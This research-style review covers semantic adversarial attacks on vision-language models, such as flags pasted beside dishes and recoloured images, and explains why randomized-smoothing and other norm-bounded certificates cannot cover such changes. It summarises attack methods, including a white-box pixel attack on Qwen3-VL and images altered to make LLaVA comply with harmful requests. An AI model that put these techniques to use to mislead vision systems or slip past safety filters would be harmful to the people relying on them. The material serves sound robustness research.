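# Semantic adversarial attacks on vision-language models and the limits of norm-bounded certification

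## Vision-language models, adversarial examples and gaps in knowledge

Vision-language models (VLMs) are machine-learning systems that take images and text together and return a label, a matching score or free text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and moderate online content. A semantic adversarial attack makes a VLM answer wrongly by changing a picture in a way that people can see but that should not affect the answer.

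In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from photographs and give each one's country of origin. They then added a foreign flag or landmark to the pictures and asked again. One picture shows adobo, a Filipino dish, with a Brazilian flag. Anyone who recognises adobo will still recognise it next to a flag, but models that could identify an item from the plain photograph often failed once a flag was in view. In the adobo picture, the model's attention (its internal weighting of the parts of an image) was much higher on the flag than on the food.

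For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. This proof is called a certificate, and size is usually measured as a distance between pixel values. Adding a flag to an image is a very large change by this measure.

### Two ways to connect pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million images and captions from the web, adjusting both networks until an image and its own caption had similar embeddings and an image and somebody else's caption did not. The measure of similarity between an image embedding $u$ and a text embedding $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

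$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

To label a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each candidate label ("a photo of adobo", "a photo of paella"), embeds the texts and the photograph, and picks the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. This method always returns a label, even if none of the texts fits. Because a single embedding represents the whole photograph, it also depends on whatever is beside the dish.

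Generative VLMs write their answers word by word. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3-VL processes a picture and a question. The model cuts the picture into small square patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into numbers. The model then merges every two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one token, the unit of input that a language model works with, so each visual token corresponds to a fixed region of the picture. The language model receives these tokens in one sequence with the words of the question. Its answers are not limited to a fixed list of labels.

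Many generative vision-language models use CLIP, or a similar network, as their vision encoder. Attackers without access to a commercial model's internals therefore often prepare their images against CLIP and rely on the effect transferring to the commercial model, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier attacks.

They also both learn from captions that do not mark which part of the photograph they refer to. CLIP's training rewards the use of any image feature that helps tell the right caption from the wrong ones, and a generative model's training rewards the use of any feature that helps predict the next word. If most web photographs of a dish also show a certain kind of street, the street is useful evidence, and neither training objective discourages the model from using it. Ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labels instead of captions, pick up the same sort of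 association. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports that recolouring a picture towards green can lead a classifier to label it "golf cart", since photographs of golf carts usually contain a lot of grass.

The web's uneven coverage of the world may explain some cultural errors, but it is harder to establish how many. Among wrong answers that did not follow the planted flag or landmark, Irawan and colleagues found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, over-predicted India (9.1%), China (6.7%) and Japan (3.0%). India and China were also among the three most frequent wrong answers for every other model they tested. They suggest that these countries are over-represented in the training images, perhaps because they are popular tourist destinations. This is a reasonable guess from the outputs, but they did not count the training images.

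### Measuring a change in pixels

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example as an image $x'$ that looks similar to a given image $x$ but receives a different label from the classifier. Nobody has a formula for what people find similar, so the field settled on a substitute that a computer can check.

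A digital picture is a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, with three for the colour of each pixel. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of differences between the altered picture and the original. Two norms, or measures of total size, matter most:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which combines the differences in all pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, so a limit on it restricts how far each value may move but lets the attacker change all of them. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm stays below a fixed limit, usually written ε.

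A norm limit large enough to allow a pasted flag would also allow changes that erase the dish. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Shifting every one by 4/255, about 1.6% of the full range, is very hard to see and gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 6. Pasting in a flag one fifth as wide and one fifth as high as the picture affects 4% of the area, or about 6,000 numbers. If each of those changes by 0.5, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.5, about 32 times as large, and the ℓ2 norm is about 39.

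Closeness in norm is good evidence that two pictures look alike, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in norm. If a chessboard pattern with squares one pixel wide is moved one pixel to the right, every value flips between 0 and 1. This is the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm, yet no viewer would notice it.

Small changes are still a problem. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-VL with full access to its internals and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. In 38% of their image pairs, the model's output named the attackers' target object, stated that it was present and stated that the real object was absent.

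A semantic perturbation, by contrast, is a visible and meaningful change to a picture: a new background, different lighting, an added object. It may be very large in pixel terms. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, drop the norm altogether. Where $\Omega$ stands for human vision and $F$ for the classifier, they look for an altered image $x^*$ such that

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x)\quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x).$$

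People see the same object as before, but the classifier gives a different label. These attacks are more realistic but harder to verify, because $\Omega$ cannot be computed. Either the type of change must clearly leave the object intact, or a person must check the image.

### What the correct answer should do

Their formula assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which is true for many visible changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, place the same dish in front of streets and landmarks from different continents and ask which country the food is most closely associated with. The correct country doesn't depend on the background, so the change is answer-preserving.

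Other edits, called answer-changing edits, change the correct answer. For example, adding a fifth leg to a photograph of a dog changes the correct answer to "How many legs does the animal have?" from "four" to "five".

Whether a change to a picture preserves the answer also depends on the question. The five-legged dog is still a dog, so the extra leg preserves the answer to "what animal is this?" Adding a flag beside a plate of adobo preserves the answer to a question about where adobo comes from, but changes the answer to one about which flags are in the picture. A model that keeps its answer constant is therefore correct under an answer-preserving change and wrong under an answer-changing one. For the same reason, a certificate proving that the answer never varies is desirable only for answer-preserving changes.

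### Missing facts and overused ones

A model can fail on a picture because of a knowledge gap. For example, it may never have learned what a particular garment is, or may have learned it so weakly that any competing cue overrides it. A model can also fail because it relies too heavily on a knowledge prior, which is what its training leads it to expect before it examines the picture. For example, it may answer "four legs" without counting because that answer is usually true.

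The cultural tests reveal gaps in the models' knowledge even when the photographs are unaltered. Irawan and colleagues found that GPT-5, in its most thorough setting, gave the right country for 66.7% of these items and the right name for 57.6%. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 21.0% and 12.3%. The name scores are probably a little low because answers longer than the listed names get no credit.

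When a model lacks knowledge, it tends to answer from a prior. Kim and colleagues showed models single dishes on a plain white background, so that no surrounding context could mislead them. The models often assigned African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American dishes to the United States. A single wrong answer can therefore involve both a gap in knowledge and a prior, when the model does not recognise the dish and falls back on a country it has seen often.

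Separating them requires comparing the model's answers on the photograph with and without the flag. If the model fails on both versions, the fact was probably missing from the start. If it succeeds only without the flag, it had learned the fact, but not robustly enough to withstand the competing cue. The comparison is less informative when the question is how many legs a dog has. A model that always answers "four" is right about almost every photographed dog, so ordinary pictures can't show whether it counts the legs. Testing that requires an answer-changing edit, which makes the visible number differ from the expected one.

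### Attack or accident

An altered image on which a model fails is an attack only if someone chose the alteration because it does harm. That person may be an adversary, or a researcher whose benchmark searches for damaging changes as an adversary would.

Accuracy falls much further when the change to an image is chosen to fool the model than when it is drawn at random. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. A picture counted as a failure if any combination fooled the classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 76% to 31%. Random rotations and shifts did less damage, though on some tasks they still lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The flag pictures fall somewhere between random and worst-case changes. Irawan and colleagues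 did not search for the flag that would hurt a given model most, but for their hard cases they chose a country close to the item's own, or one with a very similar item, because they expected confusion there.

Models also fail without an adversary. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) applied the same one-pixel transformation to every image, without searching for one that worked, and fooled the networks of the time about 30% of the time. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that moving an image by one pixel still significantly changed how state-of-the-art models represented about 40% of test images. This is a weaker failure than a wrong label, but it has the same cause. Unusual viewpoints have a similar effect. According to *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), rotating a familiar object by as little as 8 degrees can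 make a classifier fail to recognize it.

Some definitions of an adversarial example ignore intent. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, include any realistic picture on which the classifier disagrees with people, however it came about. Hosseini and Poovendran likewise call an unaltered photograph that a model gets wrong an adversarial example with zero perturbation. The weakness is the same with or without an attacker, but an attacker can find it on demand, and the average error rate on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to how often that search would succeed.

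### Early semantic attacks

Early semantic attacks targeted plain image classifiers. Engstrom and colleagues trace the finding that small rotations and shifts can fool a neural network to work by Fawzi and Frossard in 2015, and further semantic attacks followed in 2017 and 2018. Hosseini and Poovendran used colour, because people name objects by shape more than by colour. They split each picture into hue, saturation and brightness, then changed hue and saturation by the same amount at every pixel, trying up to 1,000 random changes. This produced smooth pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a purple frog. A standard network's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, dropped from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a second network, trained to resist small pixel changes, dropped from 87.3% to 8.4%. Training on recoloured pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%,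 but only against recolouring, and Hosseini and Poovendran expected such a network to remain vulnerable to other semantic changes. Engstrom and colleagues similarly concluded that resistance to pixel noise did not bring resistance to rotations and shifts.

Song and colleagues generated pictures from scratch instead of altering existing photographs. They trained a generative network to produce pictures of a requested class, then searched its possible outputs for ones that the classifier got wrong. The pictures had no original from which to take a label, so the researchers paid five people to label each one and used the majority label. In the tests on handwritten digits, one classifier was certified against small pixel changes, and 88.8% of the pictures made to fool it showed the intended digit according to the majority label.

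Later attacks also used recolouring against vision-language models. In *Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro attacked a system that names the activity in a photograph and explains its answer in a sentence. The system was built from CLIP's image encoder and a small version of the language model GPT-2, and they saw only its final output. They changed colours and applied photo filters, but left human skin untouched so that the picture stayed plausible. They could alter the named activity while keeping the explanation much the same, or do the reverse. Most of the earlier attacks on vision-language models that they reviewed had used norm-bounded changes and some access to the model's internals.

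All these attacks changed the object's appearance or position, or generated a new picture of it. Pasting a flag into the corner of a photograph of a dish leaves the food unchanged but adds misleading evidence, which can fool only a model that has learned what flags mean.

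## What a norm-bounded certificate proves and why its region does not match meaning

A certificate would rule out the effect of a planted flag if it covered the photograph with the flag in it. Most certificates for image models cover a ball, meaning every picture within a fixed distance (the certified radius) of the submitted one. Randomized smoothing derives that radius from votes on noisy copies of the picture. It is the best case to study because it works with any network design and has already been applied to VLMs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form and proved larger radii than other groups' earlier versions had from the same information.

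### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a second classifier $g$ out of it. To label a picture $x$, $g$ adds random noise to every pixel value, runs $f$ on the result, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label that $f$ returns most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each pixel value gets an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which the user chooses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so the copies are very grainy.

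Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same label for every picture whose ℓ2 distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 at 0.5, 2.33 at 0.99 and −2.33 at 0.01. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

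The proof works because altering a picture by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and $f$ cannot treat them very differently. Nothing is known about $f$ except its votes, so the proof looks for the worst classifier that could have produced them. With two labels, this turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Its share of votes for the top label falls to

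$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 1 lowers the share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. At size 1.16, the share reaches 50% and the guarantee no longer holds.

This worst-case classifier is consistent with the votes, so no proof based on the same votes could cover any picture further away. Cohen and colleagues showed that the guaranteed region is exactly the ℓ2 ball. Extending it to include a particular picture outside the ball, such as the one with the flag, would require knowing more about $f$.

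In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then counts that label among 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence. It uses this bound as $p_A$ and sets $p_B$ to one minus the bound, which reduces the formula to $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. To get a bound of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must agree. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains. Because the bound is a statistical estimate, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius is too large. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, so a company that deployed the original classifier instead would have no guarantee.

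The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the highest lower bound on $p_A$ with error probability α is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the maximum radius only to about 4.3σ.

Bound propagation, a major alternative to voting, starts with the range of values each pixel could have within the ball. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range wide enough to contain everything the network could produce, and issues a certificate if no other label can win. The result is certain instead of 99.9% sure, but Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, judge the time and memory it needs infeasible for complex networks.

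### What falls inside the ball

At σ = 1, the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify is 3.8. The pasted flag changes the image by about 39, ten times as much. Certifying that radius with the same number of copies would require a σ of about 10. With that much noise, even the average colour of a block 20 pixels square would typically be off by half the full range, and little of the dish would be visible.

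Accuracy falls even at much lower noise levels. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label at radius 0.5 for 49% of pictures, but at radius 3.0 for only 12%. With no attack, the classifier they used for the larger radius labelled 44% of pictures correctly, against 67% for the one used at the smaller radius. Results have improved since 2019, mainly because researchers now put a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, in front of the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy again by training the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. Such methods make the classifier's votes on noisy images more accurate, but they don't raise the ceiling of 3.8σ, which depends only on the number of samples and the confidence level.

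Some changes that matter do fit inside the ball. In a photograph of four distant birds on a wire against a pale sky, each bird might cover about 50 pixels. Painting in a fifth bird, darker than the sky by 0.2, alters 150 of the picture's 150,528 values, or 0.1%. The ℓ2 size of this edit is $0.2\times\sqrt{150}$, about 2.5. The correct answer to "How many birds are there?" is now five, but a model with a certificate of radius 3 for the answer "four" would provably still answer "four". Even a radius of 2.5 at σ = 1 requires more than 99.3% of the noisy copies to produce that answer. With so much noise over such small birds, a model could reach that level of agreement only by tending to answer "four" whenever it could not distinguish them.

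Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, edited real photographs to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size left the original animals clearly recognisable.

| Change | ℓ2 size | Inside the ceiling of 3.8 (σ = 1)? | Correct answer |
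|---|---|---|---|
| Small bird added to four others | 2.5 | Yes | Changes, if the question is how many |
| Every value shifted by 4/255 | 6.1 | No | Stays the same |
| Goldfinch replaced by a pineapple | 19 | No | Changes, if the question is what it shows |
| Flag pasted beside a dish | 39 | No | Stays the same, if the question is the dish's origin |

Sorting these changes by size does not separate the ones that preserve the answer from the ones that alter it. The shift of 4/255 is almost invisible, but it lies outside a ball that contains the extra bird. At the usual ImageNet resolution, a ball large enough to contain the flag could also contain a picture in which a pineapple has replaced the goldfinch.

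### Why a larger ball cannot help

This problem would remain even if radii were unlimited. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two pictures with different correct answers, a distance $D$ apart. If a model answers correctly at $x$ and has a certificate there with a radius larger than $D$, then $x'$ lies inside the certified ball, so the model must give the same answer at $x'$, where it is wrong.

If the model answers correctly on both pictures, with a certificate of radius $r$ at each, the two balls cannot overlap, because any picture in the overlap would need two different answers. So the distance $D$ between the pictures must be at least $2r$. The pictures with four and five birds are 2.5 apart, which limits the radius to about 1.2. The argument assumes nothing about neural networks or smoothing, so neither better training nor a better proof technique can raise this limit.

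Tramèr and colleagues describe the same limit as a trade-off between two kinds of failure. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not, and certificates prevent this failure. A model is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the correct answer. Because pixel distance does not follow human judgement, some larger changes do not alter the correct answer. A certificate with a radius below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ does not protect against those larger changes, while a radius above it forces an error on the smallest change that alters the correct answer.

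Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing a distance measure that matches meaning is as hard as solving the original task perfectly. Such a measure would have to place every picture with the same answer as $x$ nearer to $x$ than any picture with a different answer. Anyone who had it could label every new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

They also tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and the only vision task on which models could then resist sizeable changes. One classifier was certified to label 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel value changed by up to 0.4. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it within that limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.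 Forty people then labelled the results and agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones.

The certified classifier kept the original label on 96% of the automatic pictures, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were correct, because the classifier's answers stayed constant as promised even though the digits changed. Other defended models had the same weakness. On the automatic pictures that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended models agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

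A model can ignore such changes and still score well on ordinary test digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the data. MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and features that do not define a digit can still predict it well. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect the count. Using this clue does not lower a model's score on the test set.

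Shifts of 0.4 per value are very large for photographs, where certified balls are usually too small to contain an image with a different main object. Small objects are still a problem, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, because a change with a small ℓ2 norm is enough to hide one.

### The cost of many pixels

Certified radii are smaller still when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, as in the ℓ∞ norm. If an attacker changes all $d$ values by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. For a colour picture 224 pixels square, $\sqrt d$ is 388, and the radius of 1.16 from the first example becomes 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

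The 2026 attack on Qwen3-VL changed values by up to 4/255, so the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach about 6.1. Certifying against all such changes would require a σ of at least 1.6 and agreement among all 100,000 noisy copies.

Two papers from 2020 show that a better choice of noise would not greatly change this. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel value. They proved that for any $p$ above 2, the largest ℓp radius such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{\,1/2-1/p}$, or $1/\sqrt d$ for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

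The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of all the pixel values. Random noise moves this sum by about $\sigma\sqrt d$, because increases and decreases mostly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves it by $\varepsilon d$, because the increases all add up. So an ε of roughly $\sigma/\sqrt d$, which is tiny for a large picture, is enough to overcome the noise.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution, including ones where the noise at different pixels is related. To guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier, the noise variance at 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to $d$, so in a large enough image the noise hides the content. Both results apply to methods that use only a classifier's votes, so a proof that uses the structure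 of a particular network could in principle do better.

The ℓ2 radius has no such penalty. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because the eye, or a network, can average over neighbouring pixels. Going from 56 to 224 pixels a side allows about four times the σ and hence four times the radius. But the flag's ℓ2 size also grows fourfold, from about 10 to 39, so the larger radius comes no closer to covering it.

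### When the output is free text

The radius formula assumes a classifier that picks from a list of labels. A generative VLM writes sentences, and if each distinct sentence counted as a separate label, one label would rarely win a majority of the votes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by adding a judge, usually another language model, which sorts the replies into groups before the count. The groups can be harmful and harmless replies, the commands a robot can carry out, or replies with the same meaning. With the last grouping, "It comes from the Philippines" and "This is a Filipino dish" count as two votes for one answer. The method adds noise only to the picture and keeps the user's question fixed.

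A certificate of this kind guarantees that the most common group of replies stays the same within the radius, but the content of the replies can still change. If the groups are "harmful" and "harmless", a harmless reply could turn from true to false anywhere within the radius without violating the certificate.

The judge also makes mistakes. If $q$ is the share of replies that it puts in the winning group and $e$ is its error rate, Seferis and colleagues show for two groups that the true share is

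$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

When $q$ is above one half and $e$ is below it, $p$ is at least as large as $q$, so a radius calculated from the judge's count is safe even if the error rate is unknown. This assumes that the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Suppose instead that it passed 40% of harmful replies as harmless and never made the opposite error. A model whose replies were harmless 70% of the time would appear harmless 82% of the time, and the calculated radius would be too large.

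The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open VLM, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge and σ set to 0.5. Each harmful request, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank, came with a picture that an attacker could alter to make the model comply. The average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. One of the four plotted requests got no certificate because the model mostly complied with it even without an attack.

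With 100 noisy copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards, compared with about 1.6 seconds for ordinary use. The certified radius was about half that obtained with 10,000 copies. This is close to the drop expected from the sampling ceiling, which at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6 for 10,000 copies and 0.75 for 100.

Another approach certifies the embedding instead of the answer. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) average a vision encoder's output over many noisy copies of the picture. They prove that the averaged embedding of an altered picture keeps at least a certain cosine similarity to the embedding of the original. For example, if noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 to the clean picture and σ is 0.5, their formula guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 for all changes of ℓ2 size up to about 0.49. For CLIP, whose labels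 depend only on cosine similarity, this can guarantee the label. For a generative VLM, it restricts what the language model receives but does not prove what that model will write.

Attackers may also change the text. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider safety filters for combinations of picture and text that are harmless separately but harmful together, as in some hateful memes. They prove that separate certificates for the picture and the text do not guarantee robustness when both change, since an attacker who stays within each limit may still succeed by combining the changes. Their joint certificate guarantees that the filter will still flag an input it has flagged as unsafe after a set number of text tokens change and the picture changes by a limited ℓ2 amount. Here too, the certified output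 is a yes-or-no decision. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), it remains difficult to certify the whole process of combining picture and text, writing a reply and following instructions.

Seferis and colleagues list as a limitation that their method protects only against the same kinds of change as earlier smoothing work. Grouping free text into answers makes it possible to certify an answer about where a dish comes from, but the photograph with the flag is still far outside the certified ball.

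### The case for certifying anyway

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is, while acknowledging that real attackers need not respect a pixel limit and that certified defences are not widely used. They regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. If an invisible change reverses a model's answer, the model is unsafe whatever else it can do. The attack on Qwen3-VL shows that current VLMs face this threat.

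They also argue that nobody can supply what critics ask for, because certifying a model against every change that preserves meaning would first require a formal definition of those changes. A computer can check pixel distance, although it is a crude measure. A second neural network could instead judge whether two pictures mean the same, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the guarantee worthless.

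Their third argument is that researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that withstood all known attacks, until someone broke them with a new one. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the ball. Mangal and colleagues state this as two theorems. Before deployment, a developer can measure the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly with a certificate of radius ε. Apart from sampling error in the test set, no attacker limited to changes of size ε can push accuracy below that share. After deployment, a system can check each incoming picture for the same certificate and withhold its answer if the check fails. Any picture that passes gets the same label as the unaltered original would, because the original must lie within ε of it.

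The theorem about accuracy assumes that pictures from the data with different correct answers are at least 2ε apart, and that no change of size ε to any of them alters the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues call this assumption mild and cite evidence that standard datasets meet the 2ε condition. The MNIST experiment shows that this evidence is not enough, because a person can turn many of the test digits into different digits within the certified limit, however far apart the test digits are. The second condition then fails, which is how a guarantee of 87% could coexist with 12% agreement with people. The photograph of the birds also fails this condition for any ε above 2.5.

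Their defence answers one part of the criticism well. Failing to stop a planted flag is no objection to a certificate against invisible changes, since a model needs protection from both. But their defence does not solve the problem of balls that contain pictures with different correct answers. Their theorem excludes such cases by assumption, so a developer would have to choose a small enough radius for each question.

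Even the minimal requirement cannot yet be met for VLMs. Mangal and colleagues favour certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, because these are fast enough to check every image during deployment. But the standard attention layers in VLMs have no such limit. That leaves smoothing, which can certify a radius of at most 3.8 at σ = 1, less than the 6.1 that an attack can reach by shifting pixel values by up to 4/255.

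Even when the theorem is correct, a bug in the software can make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a certifier by Leino and colleagues that could make the computed Lipschitz constant far too small. The researchers who found it used weaknesses of this kind to produce adversarial examples for 8,682 test images that the certifier had declared robust. Cullen and colleagues worry more that people who take "certified" to mean "secure" may see no need for other protection.

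Mangal and colleagues also connect robustness to conceptual soundness, their term for a model's reliance on features people would accept as reasons for its answer. Their example of an unsound model is a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, much as a VLM assigns adobo to Brazil because of a flag. They are right that a model cannot be conceptually sound if invisible noise changes its answers. But a classifier could keep its answer constant within a radius of 1 around every photograph and still rely on the tennis ball, because removing a ball of ordinary size changes the image by much more than 1.

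## Flags and landmarks placed beside a cultural object

A model that relies on the wrong part of a picture still answers correctly most of the time, because the food, signs and street in an ordinary photograph usually point to the same country. This reliance becomes visible only when the cues conflict, as they do in the altered pictures in ConfusedTourist, a test set by Irawan and colleagues. Each altered picture contains a distractor, an added element that points to a wrong answer, which in this test set is another country's flag, a landmark from that country, or both.

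### Building the pictures

The set has 243 plain photographs (181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 instruments) and 5,208 altered versions of them, 5,451 images in all. Irawan and colleagues report 57 countries, but their supplementary list has 53.

The misleading country is that of another item in the same category, matched in one of two ways. The first uses a text model to turn each item's written description into an embedding, then measures how close two descriptions are by cosine similarity. Lemper, an Indonesian snack of rice in a leaf, is close to Japanese sushi by this measure. The second uses the distance between the centres of the two countries, which pairs Indonesian batik with Malaysian songket. Each method produces a hard pair (the most similar item or the nearest country) and an easy pair (the least similar or the farthest). The published formula for the description pairs swaps hard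 and easy, so the geographic pairs are safer for comparing hard and easy pairs.

The simpler way to add the distractor is to paste it in. The flag goes in the top right corner and the landmark in the bottom left, each at most a fifth as wide and as high as the photograph. Such a change lies far outside any certified ball. The other way is to blend the distractor in with Google's image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The prompt specifies a photorealistic picture of the item as if it were in the misleading country, with the item centred and filling at least a third of the frame.

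Irawan and colleagues then asked each model once, in a single prompt, for the item's name and country of origin. They tested 14 model settings, all from 2025: GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning and verbosity, GPT-4.1, two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families.

### How far accuracy falls

Accuracy fell by an average of 8.43% with pasted distractors and 17.34% with blended ones. Irawan and colleagues do not say whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original score, or whether they refer to naming the item or naming the country. They almost exactly match the percentage-point losses in naming the item when the full results are averaged over all 14 settings. The losses in naming the country are larger, at about 13.5 points for pasting and 24.5 for blending.

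Across all settings, pasting a flag beside the object lowered accuracy by an average of 17 points, while pasting a landmark lowered it by less than 4. Pasting both lowered it by 19 points, slightly less than the sum of the two separate declines. The paper reports declines of up to 18.4% from flags and up to 6.9% from landmarks. The flag figure matches the 18.4-point drop in country accuracy for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, dropped by 34 points, from 44.9% to about 10.9%.

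The averages combine results for flags of distant and nearby countries, which differ greatly. The table shows country accuracy with pasted flags for the geographic pairs.

| Model setting | Plain photograph | Flag of farthest country | Flag of nearest country | Errors that name the nearest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 51.7% | 35.1% | 80.3% |
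| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 56.4% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 2 points when the flag beside the object came from the other side of the world, but 17 and 31 points respectively when it came from a neighbouring country. Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 35 points with either flag.

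Irawan and colleagues' results for pasted flags suggest that reasoning helps. Over nearly 900 pictures, GPT-5 lost 18.4 points with minimal reasoning but only 9.9 with high reasoning. High reasoning also helped it name items in the plain photographs (56.4% against 46.5%). The advantage was smaller with blended flags, where GPT-5 lost 26 points with high reasoning and 32 with minimal. The paper concludes that reasoning modes bring no significant benefit, with or without a distractor, but it reports no significance test, and the claim is probably too strong.

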